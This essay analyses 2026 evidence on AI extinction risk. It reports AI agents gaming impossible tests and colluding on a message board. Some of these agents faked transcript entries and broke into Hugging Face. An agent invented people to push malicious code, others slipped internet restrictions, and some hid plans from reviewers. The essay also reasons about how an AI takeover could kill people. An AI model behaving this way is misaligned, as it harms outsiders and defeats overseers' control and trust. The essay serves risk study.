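In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, running commands as it goes. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. The transcripts include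 chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Statements about what an agent "believed" or "wanted" are based on this reasoning.

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. By mistake, this is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart ended up on the same message board.

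Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret string for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the string. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer they imagined. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find out how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

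Several details match what defenders of the default argument would expect. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction between understanding a motive and having it. The agents also sought access because it was useful in general. When METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 66 showed a broader interest in gaining infrastructure or login credentials.

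Without being asked, some agents also ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments that would help the others. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain settings, which might explain this behaviour, though the investigators did not look into it. If that is the cause, the agents resemble the barn-painting AI, because training rewarded them for cooperating on the tasks OpenAI chose and they went on to cooperate on cheating.

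Other details fit the default argument less well. The agents never aimed for much more than passing a test. They faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, but every case the investigators found was a small trial of a technique meant for the scorer. The agents reasoned only rarely and weakly about hiding anything from people. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher from a hijacked account, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. However, no agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

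Fortune (2026) reported a milder interpretation that July. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, and OpenAI said it had seen no malicious intent. They may be right, but the default argument doesn't require malice. It requires only that something be in the way of a system's goal, as Hugging Face was when the agent was pursuing a test score.

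The incident also bears on Grace's objection that an agent will seek only as much power as its goal makes worthwhile. Passing one test is a very limited goal, yet hundreds of agents broke into another company to do it. But these tasks were impossible, and an agent that can't reach its goal never gets to a point where more access stops being useful. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about limited goals that an agent can achieve.

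### Could OpenAI have stopped it?

Extinction also requires that nobody corrects the system in time, and OpenAI failed to correct its agents before the attack. Agents had already been using another message board in June. On 4 July they caused so much traffic that an internal system failed. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, wiped the messages and restarted on 7 July. By the next evening new agents were leaving one another messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several other warning signs, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article dates the start of the behaviour to May, more than two months before the breach. OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security.

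OpenAI also had reason to say that the attack was avoidable. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. This is reassuring if companies keep such safeguards on wherever they run a capable model. It is less reassuring about current conditions, because a company would first run a superintelligence internally, and OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards for an internal model.

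The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says these agents often made mistakes and could have misled the investigators without the investigators noticing. OpenAI set the period they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. The investigators did not study whether the agents involved in the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training produced their behaviour.

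The last of these matters most for the likelihood ratio. The Decoder lists questions METR thinks an investigation should answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. If OpenAI made one unusual mistake in its reward scheme, the incident would have been nearly as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard. If agents behave this way whenever developers train them hard to succeed at long tasks, the incident is much stronger evidence for the default argument.

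A ratio of 2 seems fair for the claims about goals and power. A sceptic who knew how companies train agents could have predicted cheating on impossible tasks, but probably not 700 agents cheating together. The ratio does not apply to the whole risk of extinction, because the incident is hardly evidence about whether anyone would survive a takeover. In the earlier example, the chance of takeover was 40% and the chance of extinction after a takeover was 50%, which made the risk of extinction 20%. Doubling the odds of takeover raises its probability to 57% and the risk of extinction to 29%. Doubling the odds of extinction directly would give 33%, which is too high.

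### British tests with live internet access

Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in its own tests. It had run hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

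The behaviour varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. By subtraction, it accounted for 9 of the 10 runs that included such actions, or about one in five of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are only a rough guide to the difference between models, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

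AISI had made this easier than it should have been. It had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some of the tasks were also misconfigured, so agents wrongly concluded that they could not solve them within the rules. The most significant finding for the default argument is that in other runs the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still went outside the rules, so misconfigured tasks can't be the whole explanation.

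AISI calls the evidence mixed on how far the agent understood that the people were real. If it believed they were characters in an exercise, developers would have to fix a different fault than if it knowingly deceived real people. But a superintelligence that mistook real people for characters could still harm them.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says that a second testing organisation reported more cases on the same day as AISI. The known cases came from the same few weeks and the same kind of test, in which developers' latest models faced hacking tasks with some safeguards removed, so once the first had happened, the others were much less surprising. Counting a separate ratio of 2 for each of OpenAI's incident, AISI's and this one would raise a 20% estimate to 67%, which would overstate the evidence. AISI's results add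 some evidence because they involve another company's model and solvable tasks, but far less than would justify doubling the odds again.

### Cheating and deception in easier cases

These incidents are extreme examples of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Milder forms are common. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), AI systems cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more. The summary also reports 44 incidents of misbehaviour, of which about 25 involved deception and five could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

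We should expect AI systems to cheat, because developers reward success, cheating often looks like success, and gradient descent reinforces whatever earned the reward. Someone who thinks alignment is an ordinary engineering problem would predict this as confidently as Yudkowsky would, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence is close to 1. The results of developers' attempts to remove the cheating should distinguish the two views. If the problem is ordinary, their fixes should work and carry over to new situations.

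### Can AI systems repair each other?

The best evidence for the optimists comes from an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known faults, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, invented training methods and tried them on small open models, with about half an hour of training per attempt.

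An agent's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the faults in nearly all of the open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

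Twenty-eight human researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one each time. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours and one attempt, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so is partly luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

A smaller experiment is more relevant to superintelligence because a weaker model helped train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

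These results make it harder to claim that training against bad behaviour only ever teaches a model to pass the test it is trained on. They also support Bentham's Bulldog's hope that AI will help with alignment before it becomes dangerous. But the repairs were partial. In two of the sycophancy runs, the best methods closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extended training on other tasks, which is how companies produce the persistent agents that caused trouble in July. They also worked only on faults that people already knew how to measure.

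The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these they resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed it. The researchers excluded all the cheating they caught and note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote, describes how such research could fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Much of alignment research involves vague questions, and people can't easily tell good answers to them from bad ones. AI systems could make systematic errors on these questions that neither humans nor other AI systems notice, and developers would then be confident that the next model was safe when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to such questions, and they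 chose their ten faults partly because they could use benchmarks to determine whether a repair had worked.

So this evidence bears on the known faults, and much less on the unknown ones that the default argument is mostly about. If alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, developers should be able to repair the faults they can measure. But someone who expects extinction could also think that developers will repair all of those, and that a fault they can't measure will cause the extinction. A likelihood ratio of perhaps 0.8 seems reasonable, which would lower a 20% risk to about 17%.

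### What a "very low" rating means

Anthropic publishes its own assessment of the danger from each major model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the alignment risk from an earlier and more capable model, Fable 5, as "very low" and reported no new concerns about Opus 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the fuller rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 also rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

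A company has an interest in finding its own products safe, but these assessments are not wholly favourable. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as saying that this was by far its best-aligned model and probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a more capable model may misbehave less often but do far more damage when it does. A falling rate of misbehaviour therefore does not by itself show that AI systems are becoming safer.

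The ratings also cover only the harm a particular model might do now. Hubinger considers that risk low too, but he worries about superintelligence. Some of the reasons for the low ratings will not last as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relies partly on the claim that the model could not undermine its own assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. A low rating that depends on a model's incompetence is about equally likely whether or not the default argument is right, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate.

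### Do visible incidents make people safer?

The economist Noah Smith takes the incidents in a different way. Early in 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, he argued in an interview that incidents of rogue AI lower p(doom), because society responds to them. His own figure had just risen sharply. In Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith explains that he used to give a 0.1% risk of extinction and now gives about 10%, but the new number covers the collapse of civilization as well as extinction. Nearly all of the increase comes from people using AI agents to make something like an engineered virus. His estimate for superintelligence killing everyone of its own accord has barely moved. (He says he also pressed several AI models to be more pessimistic until they rose from 1.5% to about 10%.)

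His argument about incidents is compatible with a likelihood ratio above 1. An incident is evidence about how AI systems behave, but it also changes what people do. Someone could raise her estimate of the danger under current conditions from 20% to 29% because of the Hugging Face attack and still think the attack made humanity safer, because she expects governments and companies to change those conditions in response. Their changes may not be enough, but OpenAI promised tighter security, monitoring of its agents' reasoning and changes to training, and AISI began building tools to watch its tests as they run.

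The argument is strongest if dangerous systems keep making visible mistakes. These agents left a huge record and made little effort to hide from people. If developers now train their agents until monitors report nothing suspicious, they may remove the cause or, as MIRI warns, only the signs, which would make the next incident harder to see. OpenAI's restart on 7 July is a small example, since it removed the messages but not the behaviour.

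### Can anything count against the default argument?

Defenders of the default argument say that good behaviour predicts little, because a weak system has little to gain from attacking people and a clever enough one would pretend to be safe until it could win. Critics say this makes the argument impossible to test, because its defenders can count bad behaviour as confirmation and attribute good behaviour to weakness or cunning. In the critics' view, only human extinction could settle the matter, and nobody would be alive to record it.

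Reasoning like that is inconsistent. The woman in the earlier example expected an incident in 60% of the worlds where the default argument is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, so the incident raised her estimate from 20% to 33%. Had the summer passed without one, 80 worlds of the first kind and 560 of the second would have remained, and her estimate would have had to fall to 12.5%. A defender of the argument who cites the Hugging Face attack as support must therefore accept that the absence of an attack would have counted against it.

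The same rule applies to the critics. If good behaviour in tests is a reason to expect good behaviour from superintelligence, then agents breaking into another company to pass a test is a reason to expect bad behaviour. Critics can't count every success while blaming every failure on the test conditions.

Defenders are right, however, that good and bad behaviour need not shift an estimate by the same amount. Suppose the chance of an AI openly trying to seize power this year is 2% if the default argument is right and 0.1% if it is wrong. Seeing an attempt would then raise the estimated chance that the argument is right from 20% to 83%. A year without one would lower it only to 19.7%, because an attempt was unlikely in either case. Similarly, nearly every modern chatbot is polite, whether or not it would be safe with more power, so politeness is very weak evidence of safety. It is therefore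 reasonable to say that much good behaviour is weak evidence, but not that all of it is worthless, unless bad behaviour is worthless as evidence too.

The separate claims in the argument are also easier to test than its conclusion. Defenders have committed themselves to several things that experiments could contradict before anyone builds superintelligence:

- They claim that developers can't choose which goal a model ends up with. One team could train a chosen goal into a model, and a second team, which hadn't been told the goal, could try to identify it from the parameters and predict how the model will act in unfamiliar situations. Repeated success with more and more capable models would be strong evidence against the claim.
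- They expect capable agents to pursue goals past the limits people set. Developers could give agents impossible tasks and an apparently unwatched way to cheat. Agents that stopped and told a human, without having trained on similar cases, would count against this. In July, over 90% of those on the message board did the reverse.
- They expect repairs to fail as systems become more capable. A repair that survived long further training and kept working in several later generations would be evidence that they are wrong.

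Harms sees some hope in training for unfamiliar situations, so he has reason to accept the second result as evidence if someone obtains it. He could repeat his objection that the agent may have recognised a test, but he should then say what evidence would show that it had not. If no evidence would satisfy him, the critics' complaint is justified.

Critics should in turn accept that some results would be evidence of higher risk. One would be agents concealing their actions from people over a long period, and not just from an automated scorer. Another would be an agent that keeps pursuing its own aim across unrelated tasks. Chen and colleagues' work suggests a third, a repair that passes hidden benchmarks and open-ended audits but then fails because the model had only learned to hide the fault. A fourth would be the more capable models in each generation doing more of what Mythos 5 did in AISI's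 tests, despite better alignment training.

A failed takeover attempt by an AI system would be hard to interpret because it would fit both the dangerous goals that Yudkowsky and Soares predict and the early warning that Bentham's Bulldog predicts. It would make dangerous goals look more likely and an unnoticed first critical try look less likely, so its effect on the estimated risk of extinction would depend on how people caught it and what they did next.

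No experiment can reproduce the change from a system that would lose a fight with humanity to one that would win. Someone who thinks this change makes earlier behaviour almost irrelevant should give nearly all of the evidence from 2026 a likelihood ratio close to 1, whether it seems alarming or reassuring. Her estimate of the risk would then barely change. If she started at 95%, she would have to justify that figure with the default argument, not with the evidence from Hugging Face.

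## What are the current conditions, and would changing them lower the risk?

The default argument is about developers building superintelligence under current conditions, meaning today's methods, knowledge and competition. These conditions were already changing in the autumn of 2026. AI was speeding up AI research, which leaves less time to solve alignment, while some companies slowed part of their work to gain time. Someone's estimate of the risk depends partly on which of these changes they expect to go further.

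### AI is speeding up AI research

From August to October, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain. Models mostly assisted human researchers rather than replacing them. METR saw nothing that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

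The estimate might be too high, because it rests on tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't determine whether it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions partly by saying that the details would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

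Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold that is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet this threshold. The next day it told investors that it had reached the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. Anthropic also admitted to investors that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until it had already happened.

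None of this shows that AI can sustain its own improvement without people. Klainerman compares the problem to making life from ordinary chemicals, where biologists have made many of the parts but can't get them to keep one another going. The AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed the same question in November. According to the summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%.

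Even without full automation, a faster pace weakens the reply that gradual progress gives developers many attempts before the critical one. If AI progress doubles in speed and safety research doesn't, developers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems.

### No plan yet, and rivals close behind

Hubinger said in September that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios. Amodei sounds more hopeful in his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The two statements are consistent, since a person can believe that a problem has a solution without knowing what it is.

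Anthropic does have a list of precautions for when AI speeds up its research. Zinner describes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test models' alignment by examining their internals and trying to provoke bad behaviour. These precautions could reveal a dangerous system, but they aren't a method for making a safe one. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might make it more likely that humans lose control.

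Competition leaves developers little time to investigate the risk. Amodei says that the leading American developers usually stay within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic now also has public shareholders, after raising $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market debut on record. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article reposted on the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

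### The brakes

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, dropped that promise for cases where the company has no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In June it said it would support a pause if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

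OpenAI has paused more abruptly. After the Hugging Face attack, it halted some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. When an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It later shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its instructions, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

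Amodei had meanwhile published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with almost the access of an employee, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself to the first of these and has since begun working with such evaluators. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and an external auditor. It is voluntary, as the Associated Press explained in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Senator Sanders's ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he introduced with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September, would go much further. (The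 Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists it among its references.)

Amodei announced in his November essay that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, although safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. More than 100 of Anthropic's staff are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

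Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues against taking the delay seriously. No outsider saw the original date or can check the new one, Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied, and its products went on sale as planned. Anthropic had also told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches concedes that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But because Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, the delay gives others little reason to lower their estimate of the risk.

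### The same danger, different numbers

People's estimates of the risk may differ only because they make different assumptions about changes to current conditions. Suppose two people are sure that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. They agree that the risk of extinction is 60% if developers carry on as they are and 5% if regulation, delay or better methods change the conditions first, and that the chance of such a change is 70%.

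Asked about the danger, one of them gives the risk if nothing changes, which is 60%. The other gives an average over both possibilities:

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 18% + 3.5% = 21.5%

One sounds like a pessimist and the other like a moderate, but they don't disagree about anything. The average is also very sensitive to the chance of a change, which is a political judgement and has little to do with how AI works:

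| Chance that conditions change | Risk including that chance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 70% | 21.5% |
| 90% | 10.5% |

With these beliefs, the average risk falls below 20% only if the chance of a change is more than about 73%. Most of the 21.5% comes from futures where nothing changes. If governments and companies do nothing, anyone who gave that figure has to raise it to 60%, even without learning anything new about AI.

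Both of them therefore put the risk under current conditions at 60%. A person who says 20% because she expects governments to step in accepts more of the default argument than someone who says 20% and expects nobody to do anything. It isn't always clear what counts as a change from current conditions. Companies already pause after frightening incidents, so some pausing is arguably part of current conditions, but an enforced ten-year halt clearly isn't.

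### Christiano's several estimates

Paul Christiano gave estimates of both kinds in the autumn of 2026. He explains his reasoning in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), dated 9 September. Once AI can do all AI research, every improvement in AI also improves the researchers. He thinks this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Within six months, algorithms could then improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes that would produce superintelligence. He is very uncertain about when full automation might come, and thinks it could be several months or several years away.

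Developers train agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. An intelligence explosion would make alignment harder and failure more harmful. For these reasons, he expects permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment".

He put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These "all-things-considered" estimates account for the chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive within those periods and the chance that people act to reduce the risk. In lectures two months later, he set both possibilities aside and said the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, adds that with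 realistic policy responses the risk would be lower but still "exceptionally high".

On a podcast that month he also said that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If superintelligence then had a 50% chance of leading to takeover, the overall risk would be about 17%. That fits "significantly more than 10%", so most of his figures are consistent. The exception may be the rise from 4% to around 10% in two months, but by then he had seen METR's report and hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems. These figures are all for loss of control or takeover. He thinks many people might well die in such an event, but has not given a separate figure for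 extinction.

Christiano's immediate proposal is that developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the internal systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that discovers halfway through an intelligence explosion that its models are out of control will want to stop, but stopping will not help much if a rival state has stolen the same methods. Christiano thinks better security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view that companies should stop now.

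### The case for an international halt

MIRI's researchers want governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence. They argue that developers aren't on track to solve alignment in time and that a halt by one country wouldn't be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

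The proposed agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit, so nobody could legally train a similar model in the same way, although people could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

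Scher and colleagues argue that checking compliance with the halt is feasible because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. Governments would track new chips, find existing ones and send inspectors. Countries that refused to join would face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects. The halt might last decades.

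Algorithms are much harder to police than chips. As algorithms improve, a model within the legal limit becomes more capable, so the agreement would also ban some AI research and use interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would work if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could undermine it. METR's findings make this worry more serious if AI really is speeding up research on algorithms.

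They acknowledge that the agreement would have major drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the powers needed for enforcement might help authoritarian governments. They also say that the political will does not yet exist. They reply that society accepts nothing close to a 10% chance of extinction anywhere else, and imposes strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a good argument for accepting major drawbacks to lower the risk, provided that the agreement really would lower it and that the risk is anywhere near 10%.

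### Could incentives and repairs be enough?

Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI's benefits are too large to give up and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also argues that the risks depend on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their systems, and that with the right choices, "we can make them very small". He calls his way of encouraging those choices a "Race to the Top". When new employees say they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

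This probably does spread good practices, but they may not be good enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, but doesn't argue, that careful work will be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standard far too low for superintelligence. He therefore sees a race that brings everyone up to that standard, but also gets them to superintelligence sooner, as a bad tradeoff.

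Others trust the market to limit the risk. The technology commentator Prakash Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year, yet puts the risk of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (Shapira), he argues that no single system can take control, because many AI systems will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Competition might well stop one AI from taking over, but it protects people much less if many systems have similar goals or find it useful to cooperate, as about 700 agents did in July. The need to pay for data centres keeps humans in charge only while humans control the money.

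The best argument for gradual repair is that AI can now help developers fix faults. Chen and colleagues' agents made such repairs, and Noahpinion describes a test on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. But Christiano says that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. According to Patel, Christiano expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations, but gives no current method on its own more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Combining methods might work better, unless they all fail for the same reason. The remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion, but that is when people would have the least time to check their work.

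### Has any of this lowered the risk?

There is a little evidence about whether measures such as a pause give people information or time they would otherwise lack, but nobody can measure the effect of a pause on a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Outside scrutiny has worked best so far. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that its acceleration was below a factor of two. METR read the private version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but said they might already have crossed the company's warning threshold. Zinner adds that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Nobody outside the company could have found this out without METR's access. Outside scrutiny makes a timely response easier, but it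 makes AI systems safer only if somebody responds.

The evidence for short pauses is weaker. OpenAI's two-week pause in August did not prevent the escape on 20 September, though OpenAI did stop that run. Anthropic's delay is small compared with the acceleration it is meant to offset. If progress has doubled in speed, a year's work now takes six months, and a six-week delay restores less than a quarter of the lost time. That extra time helps only if Anthropic's staff use it to work on problems that matter for superintelligence.

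A pause by one company could also make things worse if a less careful rival took the lead. A six-week pause probably wouldn't let that happen, but a six-month pause might, so a longer pause needs others to join. An international halt, if it held, would avoid this problem and provide far more time. No government has tried one, so the evidence for it consists of arguments about chips and inspections.

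The 5% may be more doubtful than the 70% in this example. It assumes that a change in conditions would cut the risk by a factor of twelve, and nothing that companies or governments did in 2026 comes close to showing an effect that large. If the change lowered the risk only to 40%, the person who said 21.5% would have to say 46%, even if she were still just as confident that governments would act.

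## If an AI took control, would everyone die?

Many estimates of the danger stop at takeover and assume extinction would follow. If the chance of takeover is 40%, a 90% chance that an AI in control would kill everyone makes the risk of extinction by takeover 36%, while a 25% chance makes it 10%. Serious people disagree by about this much. MIRI expects misaligned superintelligence to "wipe out humanity, either directly or as a side-effect of other operations", in a statement quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25% in Redwood's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*.

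### Why a takeover might kill people

An AI that wanted as much energy and computing power as possible would build power stations, factories and data centres, and use them to build more. Greenblatt thinks this expansion could eventually boil the oceans or use up the living world for energy and raw material. If the AI had all the power and no reason to keep people alive, he expects everyone would die, probably as a by-product of the expansion. *But why would the AI kill us?* likewise argues that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that came from Earth.

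An AI might also kill people because they could stop it. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers this by far the most plausible path to total or near-total extinction. An AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to guard against missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems. Once it had enough robots to manage without people, killing them would simplify the rest of its plan.

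Greenblatt replies that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that early mass killing could provoke a stronger response than quietly gaining power would. Other commenters object that coup leaders need people to govern or trade with, while an AI might not. That seems right, but Greenblatt also asks how much an AI's chances would improve if it killed 90% of people rather than 30%. An AI that had already disarmed its opponents might gain very little by killing everyone in the last remote villages.

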